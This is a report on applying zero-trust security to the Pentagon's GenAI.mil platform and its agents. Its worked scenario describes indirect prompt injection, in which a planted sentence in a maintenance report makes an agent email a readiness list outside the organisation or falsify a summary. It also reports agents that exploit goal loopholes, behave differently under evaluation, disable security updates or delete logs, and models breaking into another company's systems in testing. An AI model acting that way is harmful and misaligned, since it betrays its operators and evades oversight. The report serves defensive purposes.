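# Zero-trust security for military generative AI platforms and their agents

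## Zero trust and the Pentagon's generative AI platform

Zero trust is a security method for computer systems that checks every request for a file, application or service before granting access. The check covers who or what is asking, from which machine and under what conditions. No user, device or program gains access because of its location on a network. The United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, adopted zero trust as policy in 2022 and has given its components until the end of September 2027 to reach a first level of implementation.

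In December 2025 the same department opened GenAI.mil, an online platform that gives department staff access to commercial language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Staff have since used it to build about 100,000 agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them plan steps and act in other systems. Armed forces now have to apply zero trust, which was developed around people, laptops and servers, to these agents.

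### From the perimeter to the request

Older network defences relied on a firewall and a login at the perimeter. Internal systems trusted connections from the internal network, so anyone who got past the perimeter, whether from an office desk or remotely, could reach much of what lay inside. An attacker who steals one password or infects one laptop gains the same access and can move from machine to machine. The Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) acknowledges that this was already happening, and that China, other states and individual attackers often broke through the perimeter and could then "roam freely" inside.

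The department took its definition of zero trust from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. Under that definition, an organisation grants no implicit trust to a user or machine solely because of its location or owner. It would not trust a laptop solely because the government owns it or, by the same logic, an agent solely because it runs on a government platform.

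Official documents differ on whether zero trust does away with the network perimeter. The Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that zero trust "eliminates the traditional idea of perimeters". The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets security guidance for the most sensitive government systems, wrote in its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) that the approach augments perimeter models. The NSA's wording is closer to practice. In *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026), Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared infrastructure, discusses a corps commander who accepts risky data into his own part of the secret network. Stanton would let the commander take that risk within his own area, but anything travelling back to the wider network would have to pass through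 a security appliance first. This design still has boundaries, but they are smaller and more numerous, and crossing one does not grant trust at the next.

### One request, step by step

In August 2020, NIST published SP 800-207, which sets out the zero-trust model that the Pentagon builds on. A *subject* is the person or program requesting access, and a *resource* is what it requests access to. A *policy enforcement point* between them allows or blocks each request, as directed by a *policy decision point*. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which decides whether to grant access, and a policy administrator, which has the enforcement point open or close the connection.

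Suppose an Army supply officer, working from home, wants to open a maintenance file.

1. Her laptop sends the request. The enforcement point intercepts it, so the laptop has no direct path to the server that holds the file.
2. The enforcement point passes the particulars to the decision point: her identity and how she proved it, the laptop's own credential, the file, and whether she wants to read, edit or copy it.
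3. The policy engine adds what other systems know. An identity system supplies her role, a device-management system supplies the laptop's patch status, a label on the file gives its sensitivity, and monitoring tools report recent threats and her usual pattern of work. The engine compares all this with the policy for that file. NIST allows the policy to be a list of conditions that must all hold, or a weighted score that must reach a threshold.
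4. If the answer is yes, the administrator opens a session to that file and to nothing else. If it is no, the enforcement point drops the request, and the system logs the refusal.
5. While the session lasts, information keeps arriving. If the device-management system reports malware on the laptop, the engine can reverse its verdict and the administrator can have the session closed.

Under a perimeter, the officer would have passed one check when she connected and could then have tried any server she liked.

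NIST's model has limits that affect any system built on it. It grants access by the session, and the organisation chooses how long a session lasts and what triggers a fresh check. Checking every few hours may suit a person who opens a dozen files in that time, but it is much less suitable for a program that can open thousands. The model also always leaves some space behind the enforcement point where no further checks take place. NIST calls this an implicit trust zone and compares it to an airport departure area, where screened passengers mingle freely. Good design can shrink the zone, ideally to a single application or data store, but cannot eliminate it. The decision point controls access but does not assess whether a permitted action is sensible. It is not designed to stop the officer from drawing a disastrous conclusion from a file she is entitled to read.

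Several programmes supply the parts of this model on Pentagon networks. MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities* cites Brian Hermann, who manages DISA's cyber acquisitions, on two of them. Identity, credential and access management (ICAM) systems establish who or what is on the network, and DISA is now seeking a replacement for its enterprise version. Thunderdome, DISA's zero-trust programme, is the enforcement layer and runs at more than 500 sites. Stanton told his audience that configuring the firewalls, enforcement points and network segments is "non-trivial", and that handing a complex zero-trust environment to a combatant command without trained operators would fail.

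### Tenets, pillars and activities

The Pentagon's reference architecture of July 2022 has five tenets. *Assume a hostile environment* means treating every user, device and network as untrusted, since there are malicious actors both inside and outside any boundary. *Presume breach* means working as if an intruder were already present and designing systems to contain the damage. *Never trust, always verify* means denying access by default and granting it only with explicit authorisation, at the least privilege the task needs. *Scrutinise explicitly* means basing access decisions on several attributes at once, so a correct password from a poorly maintained laptop may not be enough. Access can then change as confidence rises or falls. *Apply unified analytics* means logging each transaction and analysing behaviour across the whole environment.

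Because the tenets don't specify what administrators should install, the department divides the work into seven pillars, which contain 152 activities. Every component must complete 91 of these, called the "target level", and the other 61 make up the "advanced level". The table sorts the 91 target-level activities by pillar, following the numbering in NSA's list.

| Pillar | What it secures or supplies | Target-level activities | An example |
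|---|---|---|---|
| User | Identities, logins and permissions | 13 | Deny users by default |
| Device | Laptops, phones, servers and other equipment | 14 | Check a device's compliance before it connects |
| Application and workload | Software and the computing it runs on | 12 | Permit only approved programs and code |
| Data | Files and records, wherever they travel | 17 | Set standards for tagging data |
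| Network and environment | Connections and the divisions between them | 10 | Implement microsegmentation |
| Automation and orchestration | Policies and automated responses | 13 | Analyse which responses to automate |
| Visibility and analytics | Logs, alerts and baselines of behaviour | 12 | Establish normal behaviour for users and devices |

Data takes the largest share, which fits a method that puts protection close to the resource. None of the 91 titles mentions a language model or an AI agent. Machine learning appears once, as a tool for tagging and classifying data. The activity closest to covering agents deals with credentials for non-person entities, the Pentagon's term for any device, service or program that holds a digital identity. Agents still fall within the framework, since NSA applies continuous authentication and authorisation to every user, device and application. But a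 component could complete all 91 activities without making any decision specifically about agents.

The target-level activities on the list also include authentication, which ranges from a single login to periodic re-authentication during a session. Continuous authentication comes at the advanced level, for which MeriTalk gives a date of fiscal year 2032. NSA and the department both describe zero trust in terms of continuous checks, so a system can be fully compliant in 2027 and still not meet their definition of zero trust.

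In January 2026, NSA published implementation guidelines that arrange the 91 activities in three successive phases. In the Discovery phase, 14 activities identify a component's data, applications, equipment, services, people and non-person entities. Phase One has 36 activities that refine this inventory and lay a secure foundation. Phase Two has 41 and begins to integrate the separate tools so that, for instance, a device's condition can affect a user's access. The activities support 42 capabilities, and a single capability can recur in several phases because the department splits larger tasks into parts.

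NSA describes the phases as modular and not as doctrine, so a component may reorder them to fit its systems. The starting point still makes sense, because nobody can write an access rule for something they do not know exists. NSA has left Phases Three and Four, which cover the 61 advanced activities, for possible later guidelines.

### The state of the policy

In November 2026 Harper still gave the end of fiscal year 2027 as the deadline for the target level, and so did Mitchell (2026) in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*. Both call it self-imposed. Randy Resnick, who has led the Pentagon's zero-trust office, said in his slides, *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025), that the deadline covers information technology across all unclassified and secret networks.

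Resnick's office has been rewriting the 2022 strategy behind the deadline, partly to cover operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as power and fuel systems. In September 2025, MeriTalk (2025) reported that Resnick expected the new Strategy 2.0 in December or January. By December, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) gave a later estimate of about March 2026. It is unclear whether the department has issued the strategy since. Harper and Mitchell, writing in November 2026, mention no new strategy and measure progress against the existing target level.

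The status of the order that put the strategy into effect is similarly uncertain. Directive-type Memorandum 25-003, *Implementing the DoD Zero Trust Strategy*, dates from July 2025. The department uses directive-type memorandums as temporary orders when a matter cannot wait for a permanent instruction. In May 2026 the Department of War's official list of these orders, *Directive-Type Memorandums*, gave the memorandum's expiry date as 17 July 2026. The department may have extended it, replaced it with an instruction or let it lapse. An extension would be ordinary practice, since the same list included a 2013 memorandum that officials had kept in force through six changes. Anyone citing the governing order in a contract or security plan would need to check the current list, because the 2027 date alone does not show which document now makes it binding.

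### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon had generative AI tools before GenAI.mil, including NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and AskSage, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Only about 80,000 personnel were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, whose estimate Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

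GenAI.mil replaced that patchwork with one portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. Personnel log in with the common access card, the smart card they already use for defence networks and buildings, so the platform identifies them by a credential the department issued. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force adopted it as their preferred system.

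Adding more models took longer than planned. On 9 February 2026 the department announced a partnership with OpenAI to bring in ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) also described xAI's Grok as already on the platform, which seems to have been premature. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials announced both additions on 31 August 2026, and that only then could users choose among the three models.

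A fourth model, Anthropic's Claude, was on the original list but was never added to the platform. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would bar the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use it for any lawful purpose. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems. In late August 2026, a federal judge ruled against the designation, calling it "illegal and baseless". Because models can be added or removed for contractual and political reasons, sometimes at short notice, access rules written around the behavior of one vendor's model will not last.

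All three models on the platform are authorised at Impact Level 5 (IL5). The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, IL5 covers unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and IL6 covers data up to secret. According to Mitchell, IL5 corresponds to the department's main unclassified network, NIPRNet, and IL6 to its secret network, SIPRNet. A service member may therefore give GenAI.mil a sensitive personnel or logistics document, but not a secret one.

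An Impact Level applies to the environment where data is stored. It does not determine who within that environment should see which file, or ensure that all incoming text is trustworthy. BGR reports that Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against stored Google search results, which some service members fear could corrupt the answers. Material from the open web can thus end up beside sensitive documents in an authorised environment. A system's output can also reveal more than any of its sources. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom describes a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. If asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, it could produce an assessment of military weakness that no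 single source contained. Lee works for a security vendor, but analysts of classified information have long known this problem as aggregation.

The department intends to move the models to higher classification levels. Mazol said in September 2026 that they would go onto SIPRNet, then onto JWICS, the top-secret network, and into special access programmes, which restrict information even among people with clearances. In July, however, Edwards (2026) wrote in *Cameron Stanley*, citing Defense One, that GenAI.mil already hosted products from several companies at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The same article quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, saying that the department was still "looking at" higher classification levels. Given his statement and Mazol's later one, it is more likely that the secret and top-secret versions were still to come.

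Usage figures also need care. The platform passed one million unique users within two months of opening. Edwards gave a figure of 1.7 million in July 2026, and Mazol gave the same figure on 22 September, adding that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day. Within days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a senior official's weekly figure that exceeded Mazol's total. Mazol most likely repeated an older count, since otherwise growth would have stopped over the summer. The officials may also have counted different things. Either way, the platform serves more than half of the department's personnel less than a year after launch.

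### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its input may include a user's question, standing instructions, a pasted document and search results, all of which the model processes as a single sequence. It has no separate, protected channel for instructions. Developers train models to give some parts of the input more weight than others, but this training does not guarantee that a model will do so.

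A chat assistant is a model with a conversational interface. It responds to a person's requests, and the person decides what to do with the responses. Most of what the Pentagon described when it added ChatGPT fits this pattern: chat, files, projects, and "custom GPTs", which are versions of the assistant that users set up with instructions for a recurring job such as filling out travel forms. A person still has to submit each form and so has a chance to catch the assistant's mistakes.

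An agent closes that gap. Someone gives it a goal, and the model proposes a first step. The surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one, until the model judges the task finished or something stops it. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, said in MeriTalk that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for reports from the field during the football World Cup, cut a 20-minute process to 90 seconds. His team builds on GenAI.mil and other Pentagon platforms, so these gains can't be credited to GenAI.mil alone. A senior official put the number of agents on GenAI.mil at 100,000 in April 2026, and Edwards repeated the figure in July as "more than 100,000". The present total is probably higher, and the count doesn't show how much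 any of these agents can do unaided.

Each request that an agent makes to another system is a tool call. The model writes out the name of a tool, such as a search, a database query or an email function, and details such as the records, recipient or text involved. Ordinary software reads this output and sends the request, so the model never contacts the other system directly. What NIST calls an enforcement point can intercept the request at this step, when the intended action is specified but has not yet happened. The database or mail server is then the resource. The subject is harder to identify. It could be the officer who set the task, the agent, or the agent acting for the officer, and the policy engine cannot look up permissions until the subject is identified.

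Stanton has argued that the Pentagon needs no separate defences against AI systems that go astray. Harper asked him about an incident in which OpenAI's models, during internal testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stanton replied that intent makes no difference, because the defences that keep an AI system out "are consistent". That argument is sound for intruders, since a policy decision point can refuse an unknown program whatever its intent. But service members create the agents on GenAI.mil and the platform runs them, so their requests can carry valid permissions.

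## What changes when a chat assistant becomes an agent

### One prompt, from login to answer

The supply officer from the earlier example now wants to shorten a maintenance report to half a page. She logs in to GenAI.mil with her common access card. In a zero-trust design, enforcement points check her identity, her laptop and her right to read the report, as they did when she opened the maintenance file. She uploads a copy and types her request.

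The platform combines its standing instructions, the officer's request and the text of the report into one input for the model. The model returns a summary, which the officer reads on her screen. Zero-trust controls have checked her identity, her machine and her permission to open the application and fetch the file, and have logged each step, but they have not checked the text of the report. A policy engine can read a label that marks the file as sensitive, but it cannot determine whether the sixth paragraph describes a gearbox or gives the model an instruction.

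The department tests the model's environment separately. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defense official said that engineers built ChatGPT Mil, the platform's version of ChatGPT, apart from the commercial model because it handles controlled unclassified information. A former official who took part in such preparations said that DISA builds the environment while the NSA looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. This work addresses containment, but it can't establish how the model will treat documents uploaded later.

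Suppose the report does contain a hostile instruction. This assistant cannot send email or connect to a database, so the worst it can do is give a bad answer, such as one that omits a cracked rotor blade or supplies the wrong part number. The answer has no effect until the officer acts on it, and she still has the original report to compare it with.

An officer who reads each summary before forwarding it provides some protection, but she can miss errors because a wrong part number looks much like a right one. Adm. Frank Bradley, who commands US Special Operations Command, expects adversaries to increasingly target "human frailty", by which he meant lapses of discipline, missed procedures and exhaustion, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). If a tired officer forwards every summary unread, she provides little more protection than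 an automatic email function would.

### The scale from chat to agent

Each capability added to the assistant creates a new kind of request. The table lists the capabilities roughly from least to most dangerous, although vendors don't add them in this order and an agent can have some without the others.

| Capability added | New request to check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | The query going out and the page coming back | A way to put text in front of the model without an account on the network |
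| Stored files | Each retrieval, against the rights of the person asking | A planted file that reaches everyone whose questions retrieve it |
| Memory | Each entry written, and each later use of it | An instruction that outlasts the session in which it arrived |
| Reading email and databases | Each mailbox, table and record opened | Text from anyone who knows the address, and more data worth stealing |
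| Writing or sending | The recipient, the contents and the record affected | A route out for data, and a means of changing or deleting records |
| Scheduled runs | The continuing authority of a person who is not logged in | Repeated attempts with nobody watching |
| Calls to other agents | What one agent may ask of another, and on whose behalf | Use of the second agent's permissions |

An agent's exposure to hostile text depends on who can write to its sources. Anyone can publish a web page, and anyone with the address can send an email. A curated library is much harder to get text into. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on a knowledge base of approved business processes and system guidance, MeriTalk reported. An attacker would first have to get a false document approved. A unit's shared drive falls in between, because many people may add to it and few check what others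 have added.

Searching a stored copy of the web is safer than searching the live web because the query stays inside the platform. A live query can leak information, for example if an agent searches for a part number together with the name of the unit that lacks it. The text that comes back is no safer, however, because it still comes from whoever wrote the original page.

Scheduled runs weaken a check that seemed secure in chat. The officer's card proved that she was present when she asked for the summary. When an agent starts at five in the morning, her card is not in a reader, so the platform must rely on authority she gave earlier. She may since have moved to another post or lost her access to the maintenance system. Unless something rechecks her access at five, the agent will keep the rights she had when she set it up.

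The capabilities matter most in combination. An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the attacker can get text to the model, the model has access to something worth stealing, and the agent has a way to send it out. An agent that reads hostile web pages and sensitive files but cannot send anything out can still be sabotaged, because text on those pages can cause it to show an officer a false summary.

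### Where GenAI.mil stands

GenAI.mil began as a chat assistant. *A first look at GenAI.mil*, by Rugge and Schaeffer, described a tool that could analyse documents, spreadsheets and images but kept no files between queries, so analysts had to upload the same reports each time. The tool also had no application programming interface (API), which would have let other software send prompts to the models and receive the answers.

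In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff build agents by describing them in ordinary language. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents could perform multi-step tasks, take in data from various sources and be given directly to a team to use. Kelly's *Gemini for Government* (2026) gave more modest examples: drafting meeting papers and award submissions, or breaking a large goal into a checklist.

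A user's account from May explains the gap between the two descriptions. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the agent creator was largely a tool for building customised chatbots. Scheduled runs did work, and his agent wrote a brief on personnel recovery news every morning. But it could not email the brief to him or his team. It could draw only on public sources and uploaded files, not on email or SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and it remembered nothing from one chat to the next. Schaeffer acknowledged that keeping chats separate might be a security measure. He wanted these limits removed, but because the agent could not send email, an attacker could not use it to send data out that way.

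The department has since connected at least one internal collection. In June the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) announced that it was moving the search functions of GAMECHANGER, a store of more than 50,000 defense policy documents, into GenAI.mil, starting with Google's Gemini Enterprise. Users got a test version on 26 June, with the full version due later in the summer. This is a small step up the scale because the documents are official policy, which outsiders would struggle to alter.

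The same announcement put the number of agents deployed in the platform's first six months at "hundreds of thousands". That implies at least 200,000, twice the official count from April. The higher number may be more recent or based on a looser definition. If most of these agents resemble the ones Schaeffer described, both figures mainly count saved sets of instructions, and few of the agents act on their own in other systems.

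ChatGPT Mil and Grok introduced longer-lived workspaces at the end of August. Vincent reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps the files and conversations of a months-long project together and has an "Offline Search" function with citations. Grok offers persistent projects and reusable "playbooks". These features supply some of the memory that Schaeffer found lacking, but planted text could also persist in that memory. Neither product's announced features included access to email or SharePoint, though the department said ChatGPT Mil would get more features.

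GenAI.mil had an API by May, although DefenseScoop reported Schaeffer's complaint that connections often failed. With a working API, a unit's programmer can write a script that reads a mailbox, sends the messages to a model on GenAI.mil and carries out whatever the model proposes. The limits of Agent Designer do not apply to such a script. What it can do depends on the permissions of the account it runs under, and an administrator who looked only at the portal would see the prompts and answers but not the actions that followed.

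Microsoft has moved further up the scale with Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product in the cloud it runs for the department. The version described in *Your AI assistant in the DoD environment* (Microsoft, 2025) already worked inside Outlook, Teams and Word and drew on an organisation's own work data. At first, it had no agents, and web search was off unless administrators turned it on. By April 2026 the department's cloud had an agent for data analysis, according to *Continuing our momentum* (Jones, 2026), but Microsoft still offered its agent builder and its connectors to outside data only to other government customers.

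Two entries on Microsoft's product roadmap changed that in July. Microsoft's *Copilot connectors are available for U.S. Department of Defense environment* (2026) marks the connectors as launched. Its *Declarative agents with Actions available in GCC High and DoD* (2026) covers agents that call external systems, update data, create records and start business processes from within a chat. A third type, described in Microsoft's *Users in DoD will be able to use custom engine agents* (2025), was still in development at the end of the month. A launch on the roadmap shows only that Microsoft has made a feature available, and military components may not have switched it on.

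A security officer who approved Copilot for the department in 2025 approved a product without agents, but by the following summer it could act in other systems. According to MeriTalk, Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent, described a similar case in which human resources staff at a hospitality company sent sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI assistant. The company had approved WhatsApp but not the assistant. An approval that names only the product will miss this kind of change, so approvals need to list capabilities too.

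Senior officials want more connections, too. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Mapes, the department's principal deputy chief digital and AI officer, said in October that components are expected to share and "expose" their data. His office's data work spans 800 sources, and he described GenAI.mil as a way to bring models to repositories that users previously could not use well. At the same event, the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles roughly 13 billion transactions, described its work to prepare supply data for AI. The limits Schaeffer found in May are therefore a poor basis for a security plan meant to last several years.

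### The supply officer's agent

An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that military logisticians might use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. In a hypothetical example, the supply officer has an agent for this work, with more access than GenAI.mil's announced features provide. Every morning it reads 40 maintenance reports, queries a parts database and emails a summary to her commander. The database also holds the readiness list, showing which vehicles can be used and which are waiting for parts.

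One morning, someone has added a sentence to the remarks field of one of the 40 reports, saying that the readiness list must also go to an outside address for reconciliation. The author could be a contractor with a grudge or someone using a mechanic's stolen password.

1. The platform starts the agent with the officer's task and with permission to read the report folder, query the database and send email.
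2. The agent makes 40 tool calls to open the reports. The enforcement point checks each one, and each is legitimate.
3. The software around the model adds the text of every report to the model's input, including the planted sentence.
4. The model proposes queries for the parts that the reports mention. It also proposes a query for the readiness list. The officer may read that list, so the policy engine allows the query.
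5. The model proposes two emails, one with the summary for the commander and one with the readiness list for the outside address. The agent has permission to send email, and both messages go.

This is *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker never types anything into the assistant. It works because the model has no protected channel for the officer's task. A report can also contain ordinary instructions, such as a note to order two of a part instead of one, so the model has to infer from wording and context which sentences to obey. An attacker who knows how such reports are written can make a malicious instruction look like routine procedure.

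In this run, the agent used its own valid credential, ran unmodified software on an approved platform and used only permissions that somebody had given it. A policy that checks whether the agent may send email and whether the officer may read the list would allow the theft, because neither check covers how the second email relates to the task. The central difficulty in applying zero trust to agents is that a correctly authenticated agent can still act outside its task.

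A rule limiting the agent's email to the commander's address would have stopped this theft, and later sections cover controls of that kind. But a different planted sentence could tell the agent to leave a failing part out of the summary, or to report it as delivered. The commander would then get a false picture of his vehicles. An enforcement point that compares calls with permissions would not detect this, because the agent would still be making the calls it was meant to make, to the right systems and the right recipient.

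The attacker in this example is not authorized to see the readiness list, but he gets it by manipulating a program that is. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, and it is older than language models. In an ordinary program, it usually comes from a specific flaw that a programmer can find and fix. In a language model, it comes from the ability to follow written instructions, which also makes the agent useful.

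An agent can pursue its target in a way its owner would never have accepted, even when no one has attacked it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. With or without an attacker, the record shows an authorised agent using authorised functions, so an investigator may not be able to tell at first whether the cause was an attack or a badly written instruction.

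### How often injection succeeds

Whoever decides whether to approve the supply officer's agent will want to know how likely the planted sentence is to work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies explain the attack but give no success rate for it, and the Department of War's launch text for Agent Designer gives none for the agents that staff build with it. The agencies also caution that results from existing tests of agent security can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. They expect filters and other input controls to "partially mitigate" the risk.

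Even a good laboratory figure would need adjusting for how often a working agent runs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the planted sentence has a 1% chance of success each time the agent reads it. The officer's agent runs every morning, and if it rereads the whole folder each time, the sentence has another 1% chance of success each day. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

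Real runs are not fully independent, since a sentence that fails once may fail again for the same reason. The agencies also point out that an agent may act differently on prompts that look the same, partly because models generate text with some randomness. An attacker who can see which attempts failed can reword the sentence after each one, which makes success more likely than the calculated odds.

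The number of agents has a similar effect. If there are 200,000 agents, the lowest number that fits the CDAO's wording, and one in a thousand reads a planted instruction in a given week, that makes 200 exposures. At the same assumed success rate of 1%, about two attacks would succeed every week. For most of GenAI.mil's present agents, a successful attack would mean a misleading answer to a user, but for agents that can send email or change records, it could mean lost data.

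These calculations show that a published success rate can inform a decision only if readers know how it was measured. A rate from single attempts with a fixed list of attack sentences is weak evidence of how often an attacker who can retry and adapt would succeed. Testing a model on its own also reveals little about how it would behave inside an agent with particular tools and filters. The definition of success matters too, because an agent that has sent the email has done far more harm than a model that merely mentions the planted instruction in its summary. GenAI.mil offers models from three vendors, who replace them often, so a figure for one version may not hold for its successor.

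### The Five Eyes guidance

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published the Australian document in May 2026. The American agencies were the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document sorts the risks of agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

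Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. The agencies describe an organisation that gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments, and the audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. The supply officer would run the same risk if she gave her agent access to her whole mailbox when it only needs to send one message a day.

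Design and configuration risks arise from how the agent is set up. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent relies on permission decisions stored at start-up. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component, those stored decisions let him use account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. Weak separation between agents then lets him reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. NIST's session-based model does not rule out the same reliance on stored decisions.

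Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected or harmful ways, including as a result of prompt injection. In the agencies' hypothetical example, an insider asks a software update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has broad write access and nothing checks whether this person may order the deletion. The agencies also include agents that find loopholes in their goals and agents that behave differently under evaluation, which weakens any assurance based on tests alone.

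Structural risks appear when agents, tools and data sources depend on one another. In the agencies' scenario, a small flaw makes a group of agents plan the same work repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output, others accept it as true, and one of them picks a malicious tool whose instructions spread through the group. The supply officer's agent mostly avoids these risks because it works alone, but it would face them if a second agent ordered parts based on its summary.

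Accountability risks arise when an action is hard to explain afterwards. When several agents contribute to a payment or a changed record, each agent's log may show only part of the decision. Full logs grow long and repetitive, and an investigator may struggle to find the step that mattered. The supply officer would need to connect the second email to one sentence in one of 40 reports, and she could not do so if the log recorded the email but not the text the agent had read.

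A single incident can fall under several of these categories, which are most useful as a set of questions for whoever approves an agent. The agencies say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They favour repetitive, well-defined work, recommend starting small, and tell organisations never to grant broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether the organisation could simplify or drop the task. Until standards mature, they would prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

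This advice is in some tension with the platform's approval for sensitive unclassified data. As an example of what Agent Designer could do, the Department of War described analysts turning images that contain controlled unclassified information into memos. On a strict reading, the NSA has co-signed advice against using agents for a kind of work that its own department promotes. But the agencies use "agentic" only for systems that act autonomously through other software, and most of what Schaeffer saw on GenAI.mil in May would not qualify. The tension is mild while the platform's agents draft text for a person to read, but it grows with each connection to email or a database.

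The supply officer's agent currently fails the test. Its work is repetitive and well defined, but a list of unusable vehicles is sensitive, and nobody can recall an email once it has reached an outside address. She could follow the advice more closely by having the agent leave the summary in her drafts folder and by blocking its access to the readiness list. However, using drafts would put her back into a process meant to run without her, and blocking access is possible only if the summary doesn't need the list.

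### Whether least privilege and autonomy conflict

Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told a Defense Intelligence Agency conference in August 2026 that AI had "completely spun" zero trust on its head, Breaking Defense reported. Zero trust had meant giving the least access possible, or none. With agents, he argued, organisations now give a model "everything it needs to be operating independently", and he called the two approaches "two different things".

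The argument links autonomy and privilege, which can vary separately. Autonomy here means how long an agent works without a person, and privilege means how much it can reach. The supply officer's agent could run every morning for a year without her help, with permission only to read one folder, look up part numbers in one database and write to one address. Removing its access to the rest of her mailbox would not make it less autonomous. For a task whose steps are known beforehand, "everything it needs" and "least privilege" describe the same set of permissions.

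Least privilege conflicts with an agent's independence when nobody can list the steps of a task in advance. Suppose an officer asks an agent to find out why readiness has fallen since the spring. The cause might lie in parts orders, staffing, training schedules or a contractor's invoices, and the agent will discover which sources it needs only as it works. She could give it access to everything at the start, which abandons least privilege. She could make it ask before using each new source, which slows the work and removes much of the independence she wanted. Or software could widen its access step by step, but then something has to judge each new request, and an injected instruction can produce requests that look like a legitimate part of the investigation. Such tasks are not a marginal case, since the Five Eyes agencies count the pursuit of underspecified objectives among the features that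 distinguish agents from earlier systems.

Army Cyber Command is building a workforce of AI agents for its part of the defense network, but has so far chosen not to give them full autonomy. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that all the agents' work still has a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). His staff monitor each agent's performance, retrain it when necessary and decide which tasks it may do alone. In The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, he compared the agents to new human operators who are "only allowed to do so much", and said that none had yet strayed.

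That record gives the method only limited support, because it is the commander's own assessment, it covers about six months, and people were checking the work throughout. Agents that stay on task under close supervision may stray once it ends, especially if an attacker is waiting for that moment. The command has shown that an organisation can use agents without first giving them broad freedom, but not yet how much freedom they can safely have, which Eubank himself treats as undecided.

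Cossa's own remedy suggests that he hasn't given up on least privilege either. He wants a common identity system that covers people, devices and agents, and "fine-grain" entitlements that bring data to exactly the functions that need it, which is least privilege applied to smaller units. His complaint is better read as a criticism of organisations that give agents wide access to save trouble than as proof that zero trust no longer applies.

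Narrower permissions limit the harm an agent can do, but they do not keep it on its task. With access to only one folder, one set of part numbers and one address, the supply officer's agent could no longer send the readiness list to a stranger. It could still send the commander a summary that listed a broken vehicle as ready. More permission rules would not prevent this, because the agent is allowed to send the commander summaries. A person or another system has to check the summary against the reports.

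Writing such narrow permissions also takes work. A few lines may be enough for one agent with a settled task, but GenAI.mil's users have created hundreds of thousands of agents with a tool that requires no programming. Before anyone can write the right permissions for an agent, they have to know that it exists, what it is for and who is responsible for it. Cossa said that the government has no unified identity system across its agencies that could provide this information, and that his office would begin testing one in the autumn.

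## Counting the agents and giving each an identity

### What a register of agents has to hold

The first task is to register every agent. GenAI.mil had 100,000 agents within weeks of Agent Designer's arrival, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. The table shows a possible record for the supply officer's agent, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry | What an administrator can do with it |
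|---|---|---|
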